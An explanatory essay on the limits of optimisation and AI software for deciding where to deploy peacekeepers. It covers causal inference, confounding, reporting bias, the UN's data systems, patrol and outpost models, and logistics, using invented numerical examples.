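# Whether optimisation systems can learn which interventions reduce violence

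## The question and the terms it needs

A deployment optimiser is software that recommends where to send people or equipment. It searches for the arrangement that minimises or maximises a stated number, called its objective, within limits such as staff, fuel and money. Ambulance services have used such software for decades to decide where vehicles should wait, and a dispatcher can time every journey to see whether the advice was good. Deploying peacekeepers, police and soldiers is a harder problem because the aim is to reduce harm to people. Software can count incidents, patrols, travel hours and costs, but it can only estimate how much violence there would have been if a patrol had gone somewhere else, and the quality of its advice depends on that estimate.

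Suppose a United Nations mission has one spare patrol unit and two districts, North and South, that could use it. Over the past three months, armed men attacked civilians 20 times in North and 8 times in South. The unit might still prevent more attacks in South. North's attackers may be a rebel column of several hundred fighters whom one patrol cannot stop, while South's may be a handful of bandits who work the only road to market and would stay away if soldiers drove it every morning. To place the unit well, the mission needs to know how many attacks each district would suffer over the next three months with the unit and how many without it. The mission will learn at most two of these four numbers, whichever district it picks.

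### What peacekeepers do and who sends them

The UN Security Council has authorised peacekeepers since 1948. *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (UN News, 2026) lists their three principles: the parties to the conflict consent, the peacekeepers are impartial, and they use force only to defend themselves or their mandate, the set of tasks the Council has given them. Much of their visible work is patrolling from bases. Soldiers and police often patrol together and make sure people see them, which the United Nations' *Guidelines on Combined Military and Police Coordination Mechanisms in Peace Operations* (2019) list as one way to deter violence against civilians.

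Peacekeeping missions also do much besides patrolling. In June 2025 the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo helped provincial authorities in Ituri hold a dialogue at which six armed groups signed an undertaking to cease hostilities, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2025). In Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, peacekeepers supported meetings between the Ngok Dinka and Misseriya communities before and after the seasonal migration. Civilian staff monitor human rights and advise local officials, and missions pay for small aid projects such as a well or a repaired bridge. According to *Protection of Civilians (PoC)*, from ZIF, the German centre for international peace operations, UN policy divides the protection of civilians into three tiers: dialogue and engagement,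 physical protection, and building a protective environment. Software that schedules patrols deals only with physical protection. If violence falls around a base, the cause may be the patrols or the work of a mediator who was staying there.

Decisions about deployment happen at several levels. A Security Council resolution sets a mission's mandate and size, and the General Assembly approves the money. The UN has no standing army, so it asks member states for troops and police, as UN Peacekeeping, the organisation's guide to its missions, explains. Under the United Nations (2019) policy on authority, command and control, a civilian or military Head of Mission manages the mission's resources. The force commander has operational command of the troops and places units under subordinate commanders, who assign their tasks. An optimiser for patrols would therefore advise a force commander or a regional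 headquarters. The Council faces a different causal question, which is whether a war needs a mission at all, and evidence that answers one question may not answer the other.

At the end of 2025 the UN had 11 peacekeeping missions, with 43,688 military personnel, 4,552 police and 2,747 international civilian staff, according to *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025* (Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn, 2026), a fact sheet of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The missions differ greatly in size, with 15,649 people serving in the Central African Republic and 59 in the observer group for India and Pakistan. Because member states had paid late or not at all, the UN ran short of cash and had to cut peacekeeping spending by 15 per cent and uniformed personnel by around a quarter.

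Peacekeeping has continued to shrink in 2026. The mission in Western Sahara closed on 31 October, which leaves ten, and the force in Lebanon, with about 7,500 peacekeepers, is due to stop operating at the end of the year, as UN News reported in *UN peacekeeping chief warns of ‘security vacuum’ as Blue Helmets leave Lebanon* (2026). The budget for 2026/27 is $5.1 billion, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*, down from about $5.38 billion the year before. The NYU Center on International Cooperation found in *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* that missions are giving up field presence and closing protection sites because they lack cash, though their mandates have not changed. For many commanders, then, the two-district problem is probably now about which district to leave, a choice that requires the same four numbers.

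Scarcity also makes software more attractive. UN News reported that Secretary-General António Guterres, in a review he presented in August 2026, asked for lighter, more mobile missions and stronger data and threat analysis.

### The parts of an optimiser

An optimiser has four parts. The data are the system's inputs, such as incident reports, patrol logs, road maps, travel times and perhaps the databases that UN missions already keep. The model uses those data to predict what will happen under each possible decision. The objective is the number that the system is designed to raise or lower, such as total attacks across all districts. The constraints rule out some decisions, for example because the mission has only one spare unit or the road to South floods in August.

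In symbols, let a₁ equal 1 if the unit goes to North and 0 if it does not, and let a₂ do the same for South. The optimiser chooses a₁ and a₂ so as to minimise

Ŷ₁(a₁) + Ŷ₂(a₂), subject to a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1,

where Ŷ₁ and Ŷ₂ are the model's predictions of attacks in the two districts. With two districts a clerk could solve this on paper. With two hundred districts, forty units and a road network the search becomes hard, and here computers help a great deal. But a perfect search through wrong predictions yields a wrong posting, and the system reports it with the same precision as a right one. So the weight of the problem falls on the model, and in particular on its ability to predict what the unit itself will change.

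### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Statisticians write this problem in the notation of potential outcomes. For a given district and period, Y(1) is the amount of violence that would occur with the intervention and Y(0) the amount that would occur without it. The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Since Y here counts attacks, a negative effect is good news. The outcome under the decision that nobody took is the counterfactual. Invented figures for the two districts show how the pieces fit together:

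| District | Attacks without the unit, Y(0) | Attacks with the unit, Y(1) | Effect, Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| South | 8 | 3 | −5 |

If the unit goes to North, the two districts together suffer 18 + 8 = 26 attacks. If it goes to South, they suffer 20 + 3 = 23. South is the better posting, although North is much more violent.

The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean of the differences over all the places in question (E stands for "expected value"). Here it is −3.5. That number answers a general question, whether patrols of this kind reduce attacks, and it would help a donor who wondered whether to pay for more of them. It does not help the commander, who already has the unit and must choose between districts. The commander needs the effect for places of a given kind:

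τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

The Greek letter τ is tau, and X stands for what the mission knows about a place before it decides, such as how many roads lead in, which armed groups operate there and how many attacks it suffered last month. If the mission has one unit to place and costs are equal everywhere, the best place is where the unit's effect, τ(x), is most negative. The level of violence without a patrol, Y(0), matters only to the extent that it helps to predict that effect. It limits the effect, because a patrol cannot prevent more attacks than would have happened without it.

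Nobody can observe both outcomes in a row of the table, because during any three months a district either has the unit or lacks it. Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. More data of the same sort do not solve it, because ten years of incident logs still contain only one outcome for each district in each period. An analyst can estimate the missing outcome from the same district last quarter or from a different district this quarter. But last quarter the rains had closed the roads, and the other district has different armed groups. Causal research consists largely of finding comparisons in which such differences do little to bias the estimate.

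A careless comparison can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Say the mission sends the unit to North, and an analyst later compares the district that had a patrol (18 attacks) with the district that had none (8). The patrol seems to have added ten attacks. Write D = 1 for places that received the unit and D = 0 for places that did not, and the apparent effect splits into two terms:

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]).

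The first term on the right is the true effect where the unit went, −2. The second is the gap that would have existed between the two districts with no unit in either, 20 − 8 = 12. Their sum is the misleading 10. The data contain only this sum, and the two terms cannot be calculated from it alone.

Commanders create this second term whenever they send more troops to more dangerous places. During the joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur, fighting drove about 50,000 people towards the mission's team site at Saraf Umra, where one military company and 32 police officers were serving. Challenges Forum's *Mission Leadership, Coordination and Integration* recounts that the mission's leaders sent another company because of the threat of further attacks. Anyone who later compared Saraf Umra with quieter sites could easily find more soldiers where there was more danger and wrongly conclude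 that soldiers increase the danger.

### Confounding, reporting bias, proxies and displacement

Confounding is distortion caused by something that influences both where an intervention goes and how much violence occurs there. In the example, the rebel column is the confounder because it both causes attacks in North and draws the unit there.

Reporting bias is a systematic difference between places or periods in the share of violent events that are recorded. A district with a phone mast and a local journalist will look more violent than an equally violent district with neither, and a new patrol that files reports can make a district look more violent even if violence there hasn't increased.

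A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Response time, patrol hours and recorded incidents are proxies for harm to civilians, and any of them can improve while the harm stays the same.

Displacement is the movement of violence from a protected place to an unprotected one. If the unit prevents five attacks in South but four of them take place in North instead, the posting prevents only one attack overall, and North may be the better posting.

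Displacement also violates the assumption behind Y(1) and Y(0) that violence in a district depends only on whether that district has the unit. If attackers can move, violence in each district depends on which districts have units, and an evaluator who looks only at the protected district will count a relocated attack as a prevented one.

### Two records of violence

Most research on peacekeeping measures violence with event data, which list violent incidents with their date, place, actors and often the number of deaths. One of the two dominant datasets is the Georeferenced Event Dataset (UCDP GED), published by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden. It includes an event only if an organised actor used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result. It covers fighting that involves a government, fighting between non-state groups, and one-sided violence, which is the deliberate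 killing of civilians by a government or an organised armed group. It excludes conflicts that never reach 25 deaths in a calendar year.

ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) includes a wider range of events, whether or not anyone died. Its coders record battles, explosions, violence against civilians, riots and protests, along with some events that are not violent in themselves, such as a peace agreement or the arrest of a prominent figure.

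The choice between GED and ACLED can change a finding. If patrols led an armed group to beat and abduct villagers whom it would otherwise have killed, GED would record fewer killings, which would look like a success, while ACLED's count of attacks on civilians might not change. Both datasets also rely heavily on news reports, so both are likely to miss an attack that no reporter or aid worker hears about.

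### From actual violence to a recommendation

Some of the actual violence in a district becomes recorded violence. Someone builds an objective from the records, and the optimiser turns that objective into a recommendation. An error at one step carries through to all the later ones, and good work at those later steps does not remove it.

Suppose, in the two-district example, that there is no displacement and that an aid agency in North hears of every attack. The records there would show 20 attacks without the unit and 18 with it. In South, eight attacks would occur without the unit, but only three would be recorded. With the unit, three would occur and the soldiers would record them all, so the recorded count would be three either way. An optimiser with perfect knowledge of how the unit would change the *recorded* count in each district, which no real system has, would find an effect of −2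 in North and 0 in South, and would recommend North. Its causal reasoning and search would be correct, but the mission would prevent two attacks instead of the five it could have prevented in South.

The steps also form a loop, because the optimiser's next recommendation will rely on data that its last one helped to produce. Once the unit is in North, its soldiers file reports from North, while attacks in South still go unrecorded.

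## What peacekeeping decision systems record and optimise

UN missions already hold much of the data that a deployment optimiser would need. They log incidents in the SAGE database, plan and follow patrols on the Unite Aware platform, and assess their own performance with CPAS. People use all three systems to help decide where to send troops. An optimiser built on these systems would have good data on what a mission did but patchier data on the violence around it.

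### SAGE, Unite Aware and CPAS

Military, police and civilian staff use SAGE (Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise) to log incidents, events and activities, which analysts can then sort and map. The mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo uses it for situational awareness and to analyse data for operational decisions, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Contemporary Peacekeeping Operations* (2025). If ambushes cluster along a road, for example, a commander may send a patrol there. But an incident enters the database only if someone on the mission's staff hears of it. In the two-district example, SAGE would contain South's three recorded attacks but no sign that five more had happened.

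Unite Aware combines information about events and patrols on one platform. In its October 2025 report on peacekeeping, the United Nations described how three missions use it. The mission in the Central African Republic uses it to plan and track patrols. The mission in Cyprus uses it daily and has added a module for managing the buffer zone. In South Sudan, it supports the planning of patrols and their approval by the national authorities.

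Sources differ on how widely missions use Unite Aware. Scoop's *UN launches strategy for digital transformation of peacekeeping* (2021) reported that the UN was rolling it out across four missions. In 2025 the UN counted South Sudan as only the third mission to launch it, and Kosovo, Abyei and Western Sahara were due to follow by the end of that year. Open Canada has written that every mission except those in Lebanon and Western Sahara uses it alongside SAGE. The UN's own count is probably more reliable.

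Patrol plans and tracks would be very useful to an evaluator because the plan records a decision and the track shows whether the patrol arrived. Neither necessarily records why the planner chose one road over another, which an evaluator needs to know to deal with confounding. For example, if officials in South Sudan used the approval process to refuse access to places where government soldiers were attacking civilians, patrols would go mostly to calmer places, and a simple comparison would make them look more protective than they were. In Darfur, the mission sent reinforcements towards danger, so a simple comparison would make them look less protective than they were.

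CPAS, the Comprehensive Planning and Performance Assessment System, covers a mission's work as a whole. Staff from across the mission analyse its indicators, identify trends and recommend changes to senior leaders, according to the United Nations. Missions also use the results to brief the Security Council, and produced 28 fact sheets for the Council and other high-level meetings in the period that the 2025 report covers. All missions now monitor their progress with CPAS, and eight of the eleven carried out what the UN calls an impact assessment between May and October 2025, as UN Peacekeeping's *8th A4P+ Progress Report* (2026) records. (A4P+, or Action for Peacekeeping Plus, is the UN's strategy for improving its missions.)

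"Impact" has a looser meaning here than it does in causal research. A trend compares a place with its own past, so it equals the effect of the mission's work only if violence would otherwise have stayed the same. Staff who know the area may have good reasons to think violence would have stayed the same, or would have risen. Any causal claim then depends on those reasons, so CPAS would be more useful to an evaluator if missions wrote them down next to the numbers.

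### Inputs, activities and outcomes

Missions report three kinds of indicators. Inputs are what the mission has or spends, activities are what it does, and outcomes are changes in the lives of the people it is there to help or in the safety of its own staff. The table sorts some common indicators into these kinds. Its figures come from UN Peacekeeping, and the rows without figures describe what a mission would count.

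| Indicator | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Central African Republic: $1,174 million approved for 2025/26, then a ceiling of $998 million | Input |
| Personnel | Troops and police in a district | Input |
| Training | 597 uniformed personnel trained in six months under one UN programme | Activity |
| Patrols | Patrols inside camps for displaced people in South Sudan | Activity |
| Response time | Minutes between an alert and a patrol's arrival | Activity |
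| Clearance | 1,357 explosive items found and destroyed in South Sudan | Activity |
| Recorded incidents | Attacks on civilians logged in SAGE | Outcome, as far as people report it |
| Peacekeepers killed by malicious acts | 13 in 2025 | Outcome for peacekeepers |
| Displaced people near bases | A fall from 8,000 to 500 after a dialogue in Fataki, in eastern Congo | Outcome |

Response time measures how quickly a patrol arrives, but it is easily mistaken for an outcome. A patrol that arrives in 20 minutes instead of 60 may save lives, or the attackers may already have left by then. A mission that rewards short response times also gives its units a reason to reduce the recorded times without improving protection.

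Accurate outcome data do not by themselves show what caused the outcome. UN Peacekeeping credits an action plan launched in 2018 with helping to keep peacekeeper deaths from malicious acts below earlier levels. There were 60 such deaths in 2017, between 13 and 33 in each of the next five years, 7 in 2023 and 4 in 2024. The plan may well have helped, but the UN also left Mali in 2023, and the mission there accounts for 174 of the 289 crimes against peacekeepers since 2013 counted in the same report. With no mission in Mali, deaths would probably have fallen in 2024 even if the plan had no effect. In 2025 they rose to 13, nearly double what they would have been without a single drone strike that killed six peacekeepers at a base in Kadugli, Sudan. A system that learned from such small numbers could easily attribute a chance increase to a failed policy.

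The Fataki figure raises the same problem. UN Peacekeeping reports that a dialogue between communities led to a peace statement, which helped displaced people to go home. Estimating how many of the 7,500 returned because of the dialogue would require a comparison with similar towns that had none. If soldiers were patrolling from the nearby bases at the time, patrol-scheduling software with no record of the dialogue would be liable to attribute the dialogue's results to the patrols.

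The United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026) states that "quantitative data alone cannot fully reflect progress or regression". The Committee, through which member states review peacekeeping policy for the General Assembly, also asked for qualitative assessments and for troop-contributing countries to send people trained to collect and analyse data. Interviews can help establish what caused a change. For example, a trader may know whether bandits left the market road because soldiers began to drive it or because the bandits had quarrelled among themselves. But the Committee also wants CPAS to show trends in colour on charts, and a green arrow would not show which explanation is right.

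### Predictive peacekeeping, proposed and built

The UN has long wanted to use data better. *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025) recounts that the Brahimi Report, a 2000 review of peace operations, proposed that missions gather data systematically for conflict analysis, planning and training. A later UN panel endorsed many ideas for using existing technology but, according to the same paper, largely ignored the political and administrative work they would require.

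In 2019 the researchers Allard Duursma and John Karlsrud proposed "predictive peacekeeping". Missions were already gathering incident data in SAGE, and such data would be used to forecast where violence was likely, so that peacekeepers could act early. Even an accurate forecast of attacks in North and South would not show how many of them a patrol could prevent.

Since then, the UN has mostly built tools that help missions record and display information. Besides Unite Aware's patrol features, it lists a pilot of mobile tools for collecting patrol data, a standard way of reporting injuries, training in data and AI, and work on a toolkit for early warning and response. The observer group for India and Pakistan developed a mapping tool for monitoring operations in real time during the 2025 tensions. Open Canada says SAGE and Unite Aware enable "predictive peace", but the UN's 2025 account of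 Unite Aware mentions planning, tracking, analysis and situational awareness, not forecasts.

The International Peace Institute (2023), a think tank in New York, found that the Department of Peace Operations too often deploys new technology before working out how it could help to protect civilians, so staff end up using it ad hoc. Working in this order would be particularly harmful for an optimiser. Its designers need an objective before they can build anything, and if nobody has chosen one, they will be tempted to use whichever number is already in the database.

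In the UN's public descriptions, none of the three systems recommends where troops should go. The software stores incidents, displays the map and transmits patrol requests, and people choose the destination. A mission may have a local tool that no public document mentions. An optimiser needs four parts: data, constraints, a model of what a patrol changes and an objective to minimise. The UN has collected much of the data and can state many of the constraints, but it has published no model or objective.

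The policy documents of 2026 call for more technology, but not for a system that learns which interventions reduce violence. Guterres submitted his review of peace operations on 20 August, according to United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations* (2026), and presented it to the General Assembly six days later. In the transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*, he asked for "a sharper focus on impact and results", regular and frank assessments of how missions carry out their mandates, and for missions to close their technology gaps. The President of the General Assembly came closer to the causal problem when she opened the meeting by asking delegates to "consider the violence that did not occur". She credited peace operations with saving hundreds of thousands of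 lives, but neither she nor Guterres proposed a way to estimate how much violence had been prevented.

The Special Committee was more specific about AI, but it focused on the safety of personnel, asking the UN Secretariat to report on AI's risks and opportunities for that purpose. It also advised that conditions on the ground and "realistic threat assessments" should guide any change in how missions are set up. However, a threat assessment does not show how much violence the troops at each base are preventing.

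The Security Council has mostly discussed AI as a danger, though it held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict. A week later, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argued that the Council had not kept pace with the wider UN in using AI for its own work, including peace operations. The Council's new informal group of technology experts first met on 18 November, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported. At the Council's open debate on 24 November, Guterres warned of AI in targeting, AI-driven falsehoods and an uncontrolled race between countries and companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). India said that AI tools and satellite imagery could help the UN anticipate and respond to crises, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India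 Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts at UN* (2026).

All of these are proposals or warnings. The one closest to causal evaluation came from a speaker in a 2025 Council debate, who said that AI must be used "to assess the effectiveness of our responses", according to the United Nations record. An AI system could read every patrol log and incident report far faster than analysts could, but to assess effectiveness it would still need a credible comparison between places that got a response and places that did not.

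### Siting outposts and routing patrols

Counterinsurgency and policing have gone further than peacekeeping towards automatic recommendations, and two published models have explicit objectives. One, from a US thesis, chooses where to put combat outposts, the small fortified bases from which soldiers patrol nearby villages. It scores the population's security partly by the level of violence. The other, from 2025, plans police patrols in the Spanish city of Málaga.

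The textbook way to site outposts is a covering model. A planner lists the villages, the possible sites and the number of outposts available, p. Let xⱼ equal 1 if the army builds at site j, let aᵢⱼ equal 1 if soldiers at site j can reach village i, and let zᵢ equal 1 if at least one outpost covers village i. Each village has a score wᵢ for how much it matters to cover it. The computer then tries to

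maximise Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, subject to zᵢ ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ for every village i, and Σⱼ xⱼ ≤ p.

The first constraint stops the model from counting a village as covered when no outpost can reach it, and the second keeps the plan within the army's resources. A planner can test the model's plan by comparing its total score with that of a plan drawn up by hand. The model's plan will score at least as well, since it has the highest total that the constraints allow. But the planner set the scores before any outpost opened, so the comparison doesn't measure how the outposts affected violence.

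Suppose one patrol unit is available for the two districts in the earlier example, and the score for covering a district is the number of attacks that would occur there without the unit. Covering North scores 20 and covering South scores 8, so the model picks North, where the unit prevents two attacks, over South, where it would prevent five.

Such a model is sometimes right. Let kᵢ be the fraction of attacks that a unit would prevent in district i. The mission wants to maximise the number of attacks prevented, Σᵢ kᵢYᵢ(0)zᵢ, while the model maximises Σᵢ Yᵢ(0)zᵢ. The two agree if k is the same everywhere. With a single unit, both also choose North as long as the unit is less than 2.5 times as effective in South, because North has 2.5 times as many attacks (20 ÷ 8). In the example, the unit prevents 10 per cent of attacks in North and 62.5 per cent in South, a ratio of 6.25, so the model chooses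 the wrong district. A planner who weights villages by violence therefore makes the causal assumption that a patrol prevents a similar share of attacks wherever it goes.

The model will favour the most violent villages if planners score violence as need, but it may favour villages that were already safe if they score calm as a sign that the population is secure. Either way, the score is based on conditions before the soldiers came.

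The Málaga model uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves its decisions by trial and error, usually in a simulation. For police patrols the general procedure runs as follows. The programmers build a simulated street map and put patrol cars on it. At each step the software sees a state, such as where the cars are and how long ago each street had a visit, and chooses an action, such as turning left. It then receives a reward, rₜ, for instance for reaching a street that had waited a long time. Over many simulated shifts it looks for the way of choosing actions that maximises the expected total,

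E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The constraints sit in the simulation itself, because cars must keep to the streets and can't be in two places at once.

The developers of the Málaga model judged it by a "coverage index". A simple index of this kind is

C = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where cᵢ is the share of the desired patrol time that neighbourhood i received and wᵢ is its weight. Take two neighbourhoods with weights of 20 and 8, and one car that could fully cover only one of them. If the car splits its time equally, the index is 0.50. If it stays in the first neighbourhood, the index rises to 20/28, or about 0.71. It would be 0.71 whether the car prevented five robberies, prevented none or moved them all to the next street.

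A reinforcement learning system that acts in the real world can learn what its actions cause, because it adjusts to what follows them. In a simulation, it can learn only the effects that the programmers built in. If simulated crimes follow past records regardless of where patrols go, the system cannot discover deterrence. If the programmers make simulated criminals respond to patrols, they must first decide how strongly, and that number is the treatment effect the system was supposed to learn.

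Coverage may still be a reasonable goal, since residents may want to see officers in every neighbourhood and a police chief can defend an even spread of patrols as fair. But a higher coverage index is evidence only of better coverage, so a city that wants less crime needs to test whether its patrols reduce crime.

### What logistics software can do

Other parts of a mission's work suit optimisation very well, because their results are easy to observe and the alternatives are easy to compare. Supply is the clearest case. Suppose that a truck must leave a depot, visit bases A, B and C, and return. The roads from the depot are 40 km to A, 60 km to B and 50 km to C. A is 30 km from B and 45 km from C, and B is 20 km from C. Ignoring direction, there are three possible round trips:

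| Route | Distance |
|---|---|
| Depot, A, B, C, depot | 140 km |
| Depot, A, C, B, depot | 165 km |
| Depot, B, A, C, depot | 185 km |

With only a few bases, a driver could find the best route with a pencil. With ten, there are 1,814,400 possible round trips, and software is useful. The planner is still comparing the results of different decisions, but road distances stay the same whichever route the truck takes. A mission can therefore calculate the length of a trip it never makes, and could check the calculation by sending a truck. It cannot calculate or check in the same way how many attacks would have occurred in an unpatrolled district if it had patrolled there.

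Fuel is a good target for the same reason. In 2026, the Special Committee asked missions to monitor and manage their fuel consumption more closely, and noted that solar power could make their forces safer by reducing dependence on fuel transport. Software can choose the delivery dates, truck loads and stock levels that keep every generator running at the lowest cost, and missions can use their fuel bills to check whether it worked.

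Medical evacuation can use a similar method. UN missions work to a "10-1-2" rule, under which a casualty should get first aid within ten minutes, advanced care within one hour and surgery within two. A planner can ask for the smallest number of surgical sites that leaves every base within two hours of one:

minimise Σⱼ xⱼ, subject to Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every base i,

where xⱼ is 1 if the mission opens a surgical site at j, and bᵢⱼ is 1 if a casualty from base i can reach that site in time. The case for speed rests on medical evidence, so the planner does not have to estimate how peacekeepers affect violence.

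Missions can also rehearse an evacuation. UN Peacekeeping reports that the mission in Abyei ran a joint exercise in August 2025 that revealed gaps in radio contact between its operations centre and its aircraft, and that the mission then set up a dedicated frequency. But a rehearsal can miss obstacles that depend on other people. The same mission has had medical evacuation flights blocked, in violation of its agreement with the host authorities, and optimising the flight route is of little use to a casualty if the helicopter cannot take off.

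Logistics also involves the causal problem when armed groups react to the mission's routes. If the 140 km route is the shortest every week, attackers may learn to wait beside it, and the danger on that road will then depend on the mission's own choice. A planner can vary the route or add an escort, but the right amount of either depends on how attackers respond. If better routes free a unit that used to escort convoys, the commander has one more patrol to place in North or South. That choice is also a causal question, and the fuel records cannot help with it.

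## Why forecasting violence is not learning what reduces it

Software trained on years of a peacekeeping mission's incident records can lead the mission to post peacekeepers in the wrong place, even if the records include every attack. This can happen if the mission trains the software to learn whether attacks are rarer where peacekeepers serve. It can also happen if the mission trains the software to forecast attacks and then sends its spare patrol wherever the forecast is worst.

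### A helpful mission that looks harmful

Imagine 200 districts, 100 of them high-risk and 100 low-risk. In a month without peacekeepers, attackers strike 50 per cent of the high-risk districts and 10 per cent of the low-risk ones. Peacekeepers cut each rate by 30 per cent, to 35 and 7 per cent. The mission has enough people for 100 districts and sends them to 80 high-risk and 20 low-risk ones. In an average month, the records look like this:

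| | Attacked, with peacekeepers | Attacked, without peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk districts | 28 of 80 (35%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Low-risk districts | 1.4 of 20 (7%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All districts | 29.4 of 100 (29.4%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Peacekeepers lowered the attack rate in the districts that received them by 12.6 points, from the 42 per cent it would have been without them to 29.4 per cent. An analyst who has only the bottom row would conclude that peacekeepers raised the rate by 11.4 points, because the other districts had a rate of 18 per cent, which was 24 points lower to begin with.

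Comparing like with like recovers the truth. Among high-risk districts the rate is 35 per cent with peacekeepers and 50 per cent without, and among low-risk districts it is 7 per cent and 10 per cent. To get one figure for all 200 districts, the analyst weights each difference by the share of districts in that risk group:

Σₓ P(X = x) (E[Y | D = 1, X = x] − E[Y | D = 0, X = x]) = 0.5 × (−15) + 0.5 × (−3) = −9 points.

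Here X is the risk group, D shows whether a district had peacekeepers and Y shows whether it suffered an attack. For the calculation to work, the choice of which districts in each risk group received peacekeepers must be unrelated to how dangerous those districts would otherwise have been. Each group must also contain some districts with peacekeepers and some without. If the mission had covered all 100 high-risk districts, there would be none without peacekeepers to compare them with. The 80–20 split is invented, but researchers who map real deployments can check how closely they match the level of danger.

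### Two worlds with the same data

Now suppose nobody recorded which districts were high-risk. The commander knew from years of talking to local leaders, but the database shows only where the peacekeepers were and the attacks took place. The analyst therefore has only the bottom row of the table.

The same row would also result if peacekeepers increased violence. In this scenario, all 200 districts are equally dangerous, with an attack rate of 18 per cent, and the mission chooses its 100 districts by lottery. The peacekeepers then provoke local armed groups, raising the attack rate where they serve to 29.4 per cent.

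| Districts attacked in an average month | Peacekeepers protect | Peacekeepers provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Under the present deployment | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| If every peacekeeper left | 60 | 36 |

Withdrawing the peacekeepers would increase violence in the world where they protect and reduce it in the world where they provoke, but the database is the same in both. Statisticians call such worlds observationally equivalent. Any learning system, however capable, takes in data and returns an answer, so the same data produce the same answer, which must be wrong in one of the two worlds. A system that makes random choices has the same problem. If it has a 90 per cent chance of giving the right answer where peacekeepers protect, it has at most a 10 per cent chance where they provoke. More months of records would make the estimates of 29.4 and 18 more precise without favouring either explanation.

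The data do rule out some possibilities. Half the districts had peacekeepers, and 29.4 per cent of those suffered an attack. With peacekeepers everywhere, the overall rate would therefore lie between 14.7 per cent (if none of the other districts were attacked) and 64.7 per cent (if all of them were). By the same reasoning, the rate with no peacekeepers anywhere would lie between 9 and 59 per cent. The average effect of peacekeepers is thus between a fall of 44.3 percentage points and a rise of 55.7, a range too wide to guide a commander.

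### A search for correlations in four missions

In *Diversity Among Peacekeepers*, United Nations University researchers Mutangadura-Yeswa, Fournier-Tombs and Kandemir (2024) used machine learning to look for links between the make-up of a peacekeeping mission and the violence around it. They studied the missions in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali and South Sudan. They combined 9 to 12 years of monthly figures on personnel's gender, region of origin and status (uniformed or civilian) with ACLED's conflict events.

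They trained a neural network to predict the number of conflict events in each of the next six months from the previous 12 months of data. Then they removed one group of variables (gender, status or region of origin), trained the network again and measured how much its error grew. A larger error meant that the missing variables had helped with prediction. In Congo, status mattered most. In the Central African Republic, only region of origin had a visible link to violence, and that link was tenuous. In South Sudan, none of the three helped, and including status made the predictions worse. The paper's summary describes region of origin as influential in all four missions, which contradicts its results for South Sudan.

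The method measures how useful a variable is for prediction, but as Mutangadura-Yeswa and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show whether a larger share of civilians, for example, goes with more violence or less. An optimiser that relied on these results would have no basis for choosing whether to raise or lower that share.

The direction of an association between military personnel and violence would not show which affected the other. In 2013, a brigade of the Congo mission received an offensive mandate in response to the M23 rebels' occupation of Goma, so violence changed the kind of peacekeeping the mission did. One specialist the researchers consulted argued that the military's offensive role may in turn have affected the conflict. Both processes could link military personnel to violence in the same monthly figures.

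The dataset is also small for the method. There are at most 144 months of data for each mission, while the connections between the network's two hidden layers alone have 262,144 adjustable weights. A network of that size can easily fit coincidental patterns in so little data.

The consultation shows how readily people can explain a correlation. Participants who had worked in South Sudan agreed that peacekeepers' region of origin matters, reasoning that those who speak local languages manage conflict better. They may well be right, but the network had found no such link in their mission, so the evidence for the claim is their experience. The researchers present the study as exploratory, and it is useful for suggesting questions to investigate.

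### What more capable AI can add

The two-worlds argument applies to a fixed set of data, so the analyst needs different data to get around it. More capable AI could help a great deal in obtaining it. The commander's knowledge of which districts were dangerous may be recorded in threat assessments, patrol requests and minutes of meetings. A language model could read ten years of these documents and rate how dangerous each district looked before the mission decided where to go. The analyst could then compare high-risk districts with other high-risk districts, as in the first table.

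Forecasters already turn text into variables. ConflictForecast, a public forecasting system, draws on newspaper articles. The University of Cambridge says this helps it detect small changes in risk in countries with no recent violence. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries and about 65,000 grid cells, each 55 km across.

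A causal comparison must use text written before the deployment. A report from a patrol's third week describes a district that the patrol may already have changed, so adjusting for the report could hide part of the patrol's effect. Extraction also cannot recover a danger that nobody wrote down. A commander may have sent troops to a town because of a phone call, and no test on the records can rule that out.

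A system trained on histories of many wars might also estimate that peacekeepers seldom provoke attacks. That estimate could be sensible, but it would be only as good as the comparisons researchers were able to make in those other wars.

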